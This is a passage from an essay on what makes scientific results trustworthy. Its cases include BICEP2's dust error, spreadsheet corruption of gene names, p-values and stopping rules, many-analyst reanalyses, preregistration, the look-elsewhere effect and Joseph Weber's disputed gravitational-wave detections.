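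Fitting a model reduces the data to a few parameters. These leave out the scatter that the model doesn't explain, and they don't show how well untried models would fit. For example, a reader given only the chemist's average of 135.03 cannot work out the three readings. BICEP2's analysts summarised about 590 days of observation in a few numbers. A reader needs the data to try another model, and two teams given the same data may well report different results.

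Classification means deciding what kind of thing has been observed, for example that a flash is a proton, that a soil is sandy clay, or that an X-ray pattern comes from a new compound, a judgement the automated A-Lab left largely to software. The label doesn't show how close the decision was, so checking it means going back to the original observation. Physicists could look again at CERN's photographs, but the flashes in Vienna were gone once someone had counted them.

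The last step is choosing the words to describe the finding. Researchers can turn "consistent with" into "evidence for", or leave a condition stated in the results out of the abstract. Readers can correct for this more easily than for the earlier steps if the numbers are in the same document and they read that far. Someone who reads about the finding in another paper's introduction sees the wording without the numbers.

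### BICEP2 and the dust

Many cosmologists think the universe began with an extremely brief burst of expansion, called inflation. This would have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light that telescopes can detect. Physicists call these swirls B modes. The strength of the pattern depends on r, the strength of these waves relative to that of the density fluctuations that later grew into galaxies.

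On 17 March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that r, a measure of the strength of primordial gravitational waves, was 0.20, with an uncertainty of +0.07/−0.05. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) reports more B-mode power than the standard model predicts without these waves, by more than five standard deviations, and disfavours r = 0 at 7.0 standard deviations. The team compared many different splits of the data to show that the instrument had not created the pattern. But the figure of 7.0 depends on the assumption that nothing in the sky except gravitational waves could account for the excess.

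Dust in the Milky Way can also produce B modes, because its grains line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and emit polarised microwaves. Dust gets brighter relative to the cosmic microwave background at higher frequencies, so astronomers can separate the two by comparing maps at several frequencies. BICEP2 had observed at a single frequency, 150 GHz. A comparison with noisier 100 GHz maps from its predecessor, BICEP1, disfavoured dust by only 1.7 standard deviations.

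The team otherwise relied on models of the dust, which predicted a signal five to ten times weaker than the one the team had found. Several of those models assumed that about 5 per cent of the dust's emission was polarised, but nobody had measured that fraction well in that part of the sky. The power of the dust signal rises with the square of the polarised fraction, so a fraction between 11 and 16 per cent would have been enough for dust to account for the whole signal.

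The March version also used a model based on an unpublished map from Planck, a European satellite. Ade and colleagues had digitised the map from a conference slide. In May, Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel argued that the map probably included unpolarised light from distant galaxies, which would make the dust look less polarised than it was. Nobody could check this by recovering Planck's measurements from the slide. The team left this model out of the journal version in June and conceded in the abstract that existing data could not rule out enough dust to explain the entire excess, though they still gave r as 0.20.

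In September 2014 the Planck team published its measurements of polarised dust at 353 GHz. When scaled down to 150 GHz, these measurements implied that dust produced about as much B-mode power in BICEP2's patch as BICEP2 had found. The two teams then analysed their maps together. In the units cosmologists use for these maps, dust is only about 4 per cent as strong at 150 GHz as at 353, while the background light is equally strong at both. A pattern that appears in both maps in the ratio 0.04 to 1 is therefore dust. Early in 2015 the joint analysis put r below 0.12 with 95 per cent confidence and found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. In 2021 BICEP2's successors, with maps at more frequencies, lowered the limit to 0.036. A reanalysis with newer Planck data then lowered it to about 0.032, and cosmologists have generally quoted one of these two figures since.

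The sky maps remained valid after all this. *BICEP2 II* (2014) describes them as the deepest polarisation maps yet made at these angular scales, covering 384 square degrees. Ade, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) report in *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* that they found the excess again when they observed the same patch at the same frequency with five similar telescopes. The joint analysis relied partly on BICEP2's maps. The title of the 2014 paper is also still correct, because the team had detected B modes, though it misjudged where they came from.

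By Bogen and Woodward's standard, the excess was a real phenomenon, because separate instruments detected it. But those instruments all observed at 150 GHz, so their agreement could not show whether gravitational waves or dust caused it. A careful reader in March could have noticed that BICEP2 had used a single frequency, but could not have checked the dust estimate, because the measurements that would settle it were in another team's unpublished maps.

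### Genes that turned into dates

The BICEP2 team knew that dust was a weak point and discussed it, but spreadsheet software can alter data without anyone knowing. The human gene Septin 2 used to have the symbol SEPT2, which Microsoft Excel converts by default to the date 2 September. Excel also converts some laboratory identifiers to numbers in scientific notation, so 2310009E13 appears as 2.31E+19.

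Barry Zeeberg and colleagues reported in 2004 that Excel could introduce errors into gene names. In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta measured how common these errors were, using a program they wrote to search the supplementary files of papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 contained errors, or about one in five. Ziemann and other colleagues later searched papers from 2014 to 2020, with a larger set of journals and a better program, and found errors in 30.9 per cent of 11,117 papers. The errors remained common despite the earlier warnings, but the higher percentage doesn't show that researchers had become more careless, because the later search could catch errors that the earlier one missed.

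A reader who finds "2-Sep" in a column of genes can guess that it was SEPT2, but she can't guess which identifier became 2.31E+19 in a file saved as plain text, because many identifiers convert to that same number. One date among several thousand gene symbols is also easy to overlook, and a program that matches symbols against a database may skip it. In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had changed the symbols that were being converted to dates, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2. Microsoft later gave users a way to turn the conversion off.

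### From matter to words

A reader can compare the √2 proof directly with its Lean version because every line of both is a statement. No rule of inference leads from a clod of soil to the colour code 10YR3/2, because the soil is not a statement. Someone has to compare the soil with the colour book and judge the match, and the reader sees only the resulting code.

In BICEP2, microwaves warmed a detector, which changed an electrical current. Electronics recorded the current as numbers on a disk, and researchers used those numbers to make a claim about the early universe. A reader with the files and the code can check how r was calculated from the recorded numbers, much as she would check any long calculation. For the earlier steps, she depends on tests that the team carried out at the South Pole. She also can't determine whether the signal came from gravitational waves just by repeating the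 arithmetic.

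## What a statistical result depends on besides the data

A reader who has all the data from an experiment and the code that analysed it can check the arithmetic behind any statistical result in the report, but she may still not know how much the result should persuade her. That can depend on when the researchers had planned to stop collecting data and how many other analyses they tried, and the data may not show either.

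### What a p-value measures

A woman who suspects that a coin favours heads tosses it twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails. Twelve tosses can produce 4,096 sequences, all equally likely if the coin is fair. Of these, 220 contain nine heads, 66 contain ten, 12 contain eleven and one contains twelve, so the probability of getting nine or more heads with a fair coin is 299/4,096, or about 0.073. This is the p-value of her result. The American Statistical Association defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed (reproduced in Etz, *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*). Her summary is the number of heads, and her model is a fair coin tossed exactly twelve times. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so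 her result is not statistically significant.

This definition comes from a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice, published a year after a psychology journal banned p-values. Most of the statement's six principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), warn against misreadings, such as taking a p-value to be the probability that a hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. The calculation above assumes that the coin is fair, so its result can't also be the probability that the coin is fair. Nine heads give the same p-value whether the coin came from a magician or a bank, but the magician's coin is more likely to be biased.

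A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. If a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, the p-value is about 0.023, which is significant. Yet only 51 per cent of the tosses were heads, compared with 75 per cent for the woman's coin.

### How many significant findings are true

To get from a p-value to the probability that a hypothesis is true, a reader needs to know how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, as with the lead detector. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and count any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. With 80 per cent power, the researchers get significant results for 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of their 125 findings, or 64 per cent, are true. Smaller studies have less power. With only 20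 per cent power, the researchers still make 45 false findings but only 20 true ones, so 31 per cent of their findings are true.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this calculation famous. He wrote R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, α for the significance threshold and 1 − β for the power. The share of findings that are true is then

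(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

When one hypothesis in ten is true, R, the odds that a hypothesis is true before the study, is 1/9. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out a simpler form of the calculation, in which a significant result multiplies these odds by the power divided by the significance threshold. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, the result multiplies the odds by 16, turning 1 to 9 into 16 to 9. A significant result from a second, independent study multiplies them by 16 again and raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 97 per cent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same point to argue for replication.

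Ioannidis also allowed for bias. He let u stand for the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as findings, for example after excluding certain patients or changing the definition of the disease. A u of 10 per cent has these effects on the 1,000 hypotheses:

| Power | Bias (u) | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
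| 80% | 0 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 82 | 130.5 | 39% |
| 20% | 10% | 28 | 130.5 | 18% |

Ioannidis then chose values of R, power and bias for different kinds of medical research and calculated the chance that a significant result was true. For a large randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, it was about 85 per cent. For exploratory epidemiology with one true relationship for every ten false ones, it was about 20 per cent, even with good power. For a search through 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia, it was roughly 0.1 per cent. He concluded that most published findings are false and wrote that this "can be proven".

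Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people think, but called Ioannidis's proof circular. He had treated every significant result as if it had only just passed the threshold, though a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. His bias term, u, also prevents the share of true findings from rising above R/(R + u), however large the studies are. With R at 1/9 and u at 10 per cent, that limit is 53 per cent. Goodman and Greenland noted that, in his results, the only designs whose findings had at least a 50 per cent chance of being true were those to which he had given at least that chance at the start.

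Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He thought that even without bias, probably less than half of positive findings would be true in most research other than large randomised trials. He may be right, but his argument is only partly mathematical, because the formula follows from the rules of probability while the values of R and u are guesses about what researchers test and how they behave. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes, even though many effects are real but too small to matter.

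### Two p-values for the same tosses

Suppose the woman's twelfth toss was a tail, and she had planned to keep tossing until she got a third tail, rather than to make twelve tosses. A result at least as extreme as hers is now one in which the third tail comes on the twelfth toss or later, which happens whenever the first eleven tosses include at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, one has no tails, 11 have one and 55 have two. The p-value is therefore 67/2,048, or 0.033, and the result is significant. The online text *The likelihood principle* gives both p-values for these tosses. In a problem sheet from the University of Bristol, a Dr Bloggs who stopped at the third tail writes up the lower one.

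Frequentist statisticians accept that the two p-values should differ. They judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly, so they need to know what other results were possible. As Franke explains in *Explicit beliefs vs. implicit intentions*, this depends on how someone collects the data. If the woman had planned twelve tosses, she could have got six tails, whereas if she had planned to stop at the third tail, she could have needed thirty tosses. Ignoring such plans is risky because a person who recalculates the p-value after every toss and stops as soon as it is below 0.05 will eventually succeed, even with a fair coin. A frequentist therefore wants a record of the stopping plan, preferably made before the first toss, and of every time the researcher looked at the results and could have stopped.

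Other statisticians think the plan is irrelevant. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the chance of nine heads and three tails is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan to make twelve tosses, and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan to stop at the third tail. The 220 and the 55 cancel out in the ratio of the probabilities for two values of θ. Under either plan, the result is 4.8 times as probable for a coin with θ = 3/4 as for a fair coin. According to the likelihood principle, such ratios contain all the information the data provide about θ. Lecture notes from Duke University give the example of Jerzy, who surveys 18 students and finds 12 who support a bill, and Egon, who keeps asking until he has found six who don't and also ends up with 12 supporters. Under the likelihood principle, the two should draw the same conclusion if they began with the same beliefs.

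Supporters of the likelihood principle find it absurd that, to interpret a result, a reader might have to guess the intentions of an experimenter who died without recording them. They would rather have the complete data and the model, and a Bayesian among them would add the prior probabilities. Frequentists can answer that a prior is also a fact about the researcher and goes unrecorded at least as often as the experimenter's intentions.

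### Forty per cent from ten tests

When there is no effect, a test with a 5 per cent threshold gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher runs ten independent tests where there is no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If she reports only a false positive, her data and p-value may both be accurate even though there is no effect.

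The same arithmetic was behind one of the disputes between Ioannidis and his critics. He argued that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams ask the same question. Suppose ten teams with 80 per cent power test each of the 1,000 hypotheses. At least one team will get a significant result for practically all of the 100 true hypotheses, but also for about 361 of the 900 false ones, so only 22 per cent of the hypotheses with a significant result are true. Goodman and Greenland replied that the proportion of false findings does not rise. They are correct if one counts individual results, since there are 800 true positives and 450 false ones, and 64 per cent are true, as before. A reader who sees all ten results can also usually tell true hypotheses from false ones, since about eight teams will detect a real effect. She has to rely on the 22 per cent figure only if the negative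 results are not published.

A single researcher can run many tests without thinking of them as separate attempts. She has to decide whom to exclude, how to measure the outcome and which other variables to adjust for, and each combination of choices may give a different p-value. This range of defensible analyses is called analytic flexibility. Alternative analyses of one dataset usually give similar results, so ten of them produce a false positive less often than ten independent tests would (about 40 per cent of the time), but still more often than 5 per cent. If she runs only one analysis, but picks it after looking at the data and would have picked another had the data looked different, her procedure still had more than one way to produce a significant result. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

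### One dataset, many analysts

Several projects have given the same data to many analysts to find out how much these choices matter. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 146,028 pairings of 3,147 referees with 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a red card for the darkest players with those for the lightest, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of other variables in their analyses, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their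 results.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) responded with a reanalysis, *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 multi-analyst study, they found that the teams had interpreted the question in four different ways, and they blamed the disagreement on the question's lack of clarity. For instance, asking whether dark-skinned players get more red cards requires adjusting for different variables than asking whether they get more red cards for the same fouls. This finding weakens the case that equally good analyses of a single question disagree. But it is less reassuring for readers of ordinary papers, which often state their questions just as loosely.

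Judging results by statistical significance can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90 per cent of the standardised estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the teams had found an effect close to zero, and they differed mainly in whether it passed the threshold for significance.

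Teams analysing the same brain scans have also reached different conclusions. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) describes a study in which 70 teams received scans of 108 people, taken while they decided whether to accept gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3 per cent of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, 5.7 per cent did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4 and 37.1 per cent did. Researchers who bet on the outcome, including some who had analysed the scans themselves, expected far more significant results than the teams reported.

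The teams' maps of brain activity agreed more than their conclusions did. For each hypothesis, most teams' maps were strongly correlated before they applied a significance threshold, and when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found activity that the teams agreed on. *Go Figure* complains that papers citing the study usually omit this agreement. Some of the disagreement also came from plain error, since at least four teams used models that failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task.

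The researchers in all of these projects chose their datasets, perhaps because the data were unusually open to argument. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) instead took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For these, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five per study. They reached the original conclusion in 74 per cent of cases, an inconclusive or null result in 24 per cent and the opposite conclusion in 2 per cent. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 studies, though most analysts did for 80. Effect sizes agreed less well. Only about a third were within 0.05 of the original, measured in Cohen's d, a standard scale, and 57 per cent were within 0.20.

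Aczel and colleagues found that experiments held up better than observational studies, while analysts' self-rated expertise and sample size made little difference. The true spread could be wider than they found, because most studies had only five analysts, who had all read the original paper, and because the team excluded studies whose results nobody could reproduce. It could also be narrower, if some analysts made poor choices. Agreement of 74 per cent on one dataset is not equivalent to success in 74 per cent of replications. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns against pooling such estimates as if they came from separate samples, since an odd feature of the data affects them all.

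Human projects on this scale are slow, so some researchers now use AI models as the analysts. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football data, and an AI auditor judged 3,303 of them methodologically acceptable. At one extreme, analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and at the other, they were told to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses done under the strongest instructions to find support, but the results that passed still tended to match the analysts' instructions.

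In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents list and run the defensible ways of analysing ten published studies, mostly of information systems, which produced 1,755 estimates. The share of valid analyses in which a conclusion kept its direction and stayed significant ranged from 0 to 78 per cent. Most effects kept their direction but tended to lose significance. However, an AI agent decided which analyses were valid, and its judgement needs checking. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts closely examined five alternative analyses that AI had proposed for published papers. Two seemed to change the conclusions meaningfully, but in both cases the experts thought the original choice was probably easier to defend.

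### Severe tests and plans made in advance

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's severity requirement gives a general reason why the search matters. Under this requirement, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The chemist's three readings averaged 135.03 °C, with a standard error of 0.12 °C. Suppose his thermometer was accurate and the scatter was normal with that standard error. If the powder melted at 134.8 °C or below, he would have got an average below 135.03 °C at least 97 per cent of the time, so the claim that it melts above 134.8 °C has passed a severe test. The claim that it melts above 135.0 °C has not, because if it melted at exactly 135.0 °C, he would have got an average below 135.03 °C only 60 per cent of the time.

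Suppose a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level and reports whichever comes out significant. If there are no real effects, she has a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing. A reader who assumes she ran only one test will think that chance was 95 per cent. On Mayo's view, her result is much weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single planned test. But readers can judge the severity of a test only if they know what the researcher would have done with other data.

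Preregistration is meant to let readers compare a paper with a dated, public plan that the researchers filed before they saw the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Twelve of those 25 reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which suggests that researchers might have presented that outcome as the main one if they had not registered. But other things had also changed, and better routine care may have made it harder to show that new treatments helped.

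Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and commits to publishing the result whatever it is. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Psychologists may choose this format for their less likely ideas, so the format may not explain the whole gap. This comparison is good evidence that positive results become rarer when researchers commit to a plan in advance, but it doesn't show directly that the remaining positive results are more often true.

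Planning an analysis in advance also doesn't make it better than the alternatives. In the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues, the average effect size was 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the original studies. They expect preregistration to shrink this difference, which could reflect opportunistic choices by the original researchers. But they expect it to have little effect on how much results vary between analysts, because committing to one defensible analysis leaves the others unexplored. They have not tested either prediction.

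Blind analysis lets researchers look at the data while hiding the answer from them. In the 1930s the American physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which he had his machinist set at roughly 340 degrees. He measured the angle exactly only when he was ready to publish, so until then he could not know whether a correction was moving his result towards the value he expected. Physicists today often add a secret number to the data or cover up the region where a signal would appear. OPERA used outdated settings for the same purpose, but blinding could not prevent the error caused by a loose connector that delayed a signal.

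### Five sigma and the number of places searched

Particle physicists use a much stricter threshold than 0.05. By convention, they claim a discovery only when an excess is at least five standard deviations, or five sigma, above what known processes should produce. Chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. One reason they use such a strict threshold is that they search in many places. If an excess has probability p of arising by chance in one place, the probability that it arises somewhere among N independent places is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly Np when p is very small. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they distinguish the local significance of an excess from its global significance, which accounts for all the places they searched.

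In December 2015, physicists working on ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV, which could have come from an unknown particle. If there was no such particle, the chance of an excess at least that large at that energy was about 1 in 21,000 (a local significance of 3.9 sigma). But the physicists had searched a wide range of energies and would have been just as interested in an excess at 900 GeV. The chance of an excess at least as significant anywhere in that range was about 1 in 56 (a global significance of 2.1 sigma). By the following August, theorists had written hundreds of papers about the possible particle, but ATLAS and its rival CMS had collected several times more data and the excess had disappeared.

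A correction for searching in many places accounts only for the places that someone counted. Even a correct global significance measures only how unlikely the result would be by chance, so it doesn't rule out other errors. OPERA reported neutrinos arriving earlier than light would have, at 6.0 sigma, and BICEP2 disfavoured the absence of primordial gravitational waves at 7.0 sigma. A badly connected fibre-optic cable contributed to the OPERA result, and dust in our galaxy could explain the BICEP2 signal.

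### The first attempt and the four-thousandth

A proof's validity does not depend on how many attempts came before it, so a mathematician checking one of OpenAI's manuscripts does not need to know that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. But if a laboratory tested 4,000 false hypotheses at the 5 per cent threshold, it would get about 200 significant results. If it published only those, a reader could check every line of data and code in all 200 papers and find no mistake, even though every hypothesis was false.

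Searching through many arguments affects how much trust a proof deserves before anyone has checked it. Someone who generates thousands of arguments and keeps those that convince a tired referee will collect persuasive errors as well as valid proofs. But a more careful referee can find those errors, because they are in the text. A false positive picked from 4,000 properly conducted tests contains no such error. Exposing it requires testing the same hypothesis on new data, where it again has only a 5 per cent chance of coming out significant.

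A Bayesian can object that the problem lies with p-values. If she has all the data and a prior probability for each hypothesis, Bayes's theorem gives her a new probability for each, regardless of how many other, unrelated hypotheses somebody tested. If one coin in 1,000 lands heads three times in four and the rest are fair, a coin that lands heads nine times in twelve tosses has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being biased, because biased coins are so rare. She is also fairly safe from people who keep tossing until they like the result. If the coin is fair and someone specified a particular rival hypothesis beforehand, the chance that the data will ever favour that rival by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long they toss.

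I think this answer is right for a Bayesian who really has all the data.

A reader of a published report seldom sees all the data. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin twelve times in each of twenty runs and reports only the run with the most heads, which had nine heads and three tails. If the reader assumes this was the only run, the result favours a coin that lands heads three times in four over a fair one by 4.8 to 1. But such a coin would almost certainly have produced ten or more heads in at least one of the twenty runs. Once the reader knows that nine was the highest of twenty, the same result favours the fair coin by about 9,000 to 1, so a Bayesian needs to know the number of runs as much as a frequentist does.

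Having all the data does not settle the analysis either. A Bayesian with the complete football records still has to choose among the 21 combinations of variables, or decide how much weight to give each. She also needs priors, and some popular ways of choosing them make the result depend on the stopping plan again. According to another set of notes from Duke University, "objective" Bayesian analysis, which derives priors from formal rules, violates the likelihood principle just as classical statistics does. With one common rule, due to Harold Jeffreys, the woman's nine heads and three tails give an average estimate of 0.73 for the coin's chance of heads if she had planned twelve tosses, and 0.76 if she had planned to stop at the third tail.

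A Bayesian can state her priors and model in the report, and a reader who disagrees with them can substitute her own and recalculate. But if the researcher left out nineteen runs, the reader cannot supply their results.

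## How experimenters show that a result is not an artefact

A researcher can report every run and every analysis and still be wrong, because her equipment may have produced the effect. An effect that comes from the apparatus, the sample preparation or the analysis, rather than the thing under study, is called an artefact. OPERA's neutrinos, for example, seemed to arrive early because of a loose connector. To rule out an artefact, an experimenter has to show that her instrument works. The chemist could do this by putting his thermometer in freezing indium and checking that it read 156.6 °C. This is much harder when the instrument is the first of its kind and nobody knows what it should show.

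### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experimenters in this position go round in a circle. He first made the argument in 1975, about attempts to detect gravitational waves, and later called it the experimenters' regress, as Collins (2018) recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*. It has four steps:

1. A detector's output is evidence about gravitational waves only if the detector works.
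2. The only reliable sign that a new kind of detector works is that it gives the right output.
3. The right output is a signal if detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and no signal if they are not.
4. Whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth is what the experimenters want to find out.

Someone who believes in the waves can therefore dismiss any detector that finds nothing as badly built, and a disbeliever can do the same with any detector that finds something. Building another detector doesn't settle the dispute, because they can argue about that one too. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Collins bases on skill. Running a delicate experiment takes abilities that nobody can fully write down, so no checklist can establish that somebody ran it properly.

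Many instruments avoid the circle. Collins also studied physicists who were building a powerful new type of laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes his admission that nobody ever disagreed about whether such a laser was working, since a working one could vaporise concrete. His main example, the detection of gravitational waves, had no such test.

### Weber's bars

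According to general relativity, a gravitational wave alternately stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through by a tiny fraction of its length. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reasoned that a strong burst would make a metal bar ring, as sound can a tuning fork. His aluminium cylinders were each about 1.5 metres long and weighed 1.4 tonnes (Bartusiak 2000, *Bars and Measures*). Crystals around the middle of each cylinder turned its vibrations into a voltage.

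Weber looked for gravitational waves by measuring vibrations in metal bars. A bar always vibrates a little because its atoms are moving, so he used two, one in Maryland and one about 1,100 km away near Chicago, and looked for moments when both crossed a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other. Starting in December 1968, he found 17 such events in 81 days. To check that these were not accidents, he compared the signal from one bar with a delayed signal from the other. The delay separates pulses that had a common cause but doesn't change the number of accidental matches to expect. The count fell, which suggested that some of the matches were real. He also monitored earthquakes, cosmic rays and electromagnetic disturbances, found nothing that explained the events, and announced in June 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves.

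Theorists found it hard to explain the gravitational waves Weber reported. If the waves came from the centre of the galaxy, as he believed, each burst would have converted roughly the mass of the Sun into gravitational energy. He was soon reporting about one burst a day, and at that rate the galaxy would have used up its mass long ago. In 1972 William Press and Kip Thorne wrote that Weber was reporting at least 1,000 times as many bursts as astrophysicists expected, but they still allowed that he might have found something new.

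Other experimenters found no gravitational waves. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) lists negative results from Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories, James Levine and Richard Garwin at IBM, and Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow, and says that almost everyone in the field had rejected Weber's claim by 1975. Weber replied that none of his critics had built the same instrument. Some had used smaller bars or put the crystals in a different place. Two groups in Munich and Frascati then built close copies, with the crystals around the middle of the bar. Bartusiak reports that they saw nothing in 150 days of running, though Weber's rate implied at least one pulse a day. In 1974, however, Weber cited the Munich and Frascati collaboration as the only other group with a statistically significant number of coincidences.

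Garwin attacked Weber's analysis in a letter published with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a programming error. Weber's computer read the data in records of 1,000 intervals of 0.1 seconds each. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program paired that event with the next one from the other bar, even if the two did not coincide. Douglass showed that this error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a tape from early June 1973.

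Weber had also compared one of his bars with Douglass's. Lee and Weber's *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland* reports one seven-day comparison, with 391 coincidences where 338 were expected by chance. But Weber's group had assumed that both laboratories used the same clock time, when one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. Garwin pointed out that an excess Weber had presented at a conference therefore came from signals recorded four hours and 1.2 seconds apart, too far apart to have come from the same gravitational wave.

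Garwin suspected that Weber had also chosen his thresholds to suit the result. To show that this could create a signal, Levine cut two streams of random numbers into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept the pair that gave the most coincidences. Chance should have produced 1,811 in total, and he got 258 more, an excess of six standard deviations. This did not show that Weber had chosen his thresholds this way, and he denied it. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017) describes a 1976 paper in which Weber's group found an excess at every threshold they tried, from 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations. Apparently no physicist thought the paper worth answering.

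Weber replied to Garwin that he had never relied on the computer analysis of a single series of tapes, and that the tape Garwin discussed still gave eight events a day after correction. He added that two of the laboratories that rechecked it had made larger mistakes than his own. He pointed out that Garwin's bar had a tenth of the mass of Weber's smallest working detector.

### Calibration by electrostatic pulses

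Tyson's more basic complaint was that Weber had never fed a known amount of energy into a bar to find out what it could detect. Tyson had done this with his own bar by applying a set voltage and recording the response. Weber's critics eventually persuaded him to calibrate in a similar way, and the results seemed to show that the critics' detectors were at least as sensitive as his. The critics' method of analysis picked up the test pulses, but Weber's method missed them, even when the critics used it themselves.

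The critics' "linear" algorithm tracked changes in both the size and the timing of a bar's vibration, whereas Weber's "nonlinear" one tracked only changes in its energy. Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses like those in the test. He concluded that gravitational waves must arrive as longer pulses, since only his algorithm had found them. Collins sees this as an example of the regress, because a disagreement about who had the better detector had become one about what the waves were like. But other physicists could test Weber's suggestion, and when they ran his algorithm on their own data and searched for long pulses, they again found nothing.

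Weber also suggested that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the metal, producing a larger signal than theory allowed. Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to cross the detection threshold, and in two months none became detectable. They also injected five equal pulses in quick succession. If Weber was right, the first would use up the stored energy and the last would look smaller, but all five looked the same.

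According to Collins, the electrostatic pulses were only a surrogate for gravitational waves. Calibrating with them assumes that they affect the bar in nearly the same way as a wave would. One physicist objected at the time that a pulse acts on one end of a bar while a wave acts on all of it, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting electrostatic calibration. Weber could even have rejected calibration with the rotating bar, since the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a gravitational wave.

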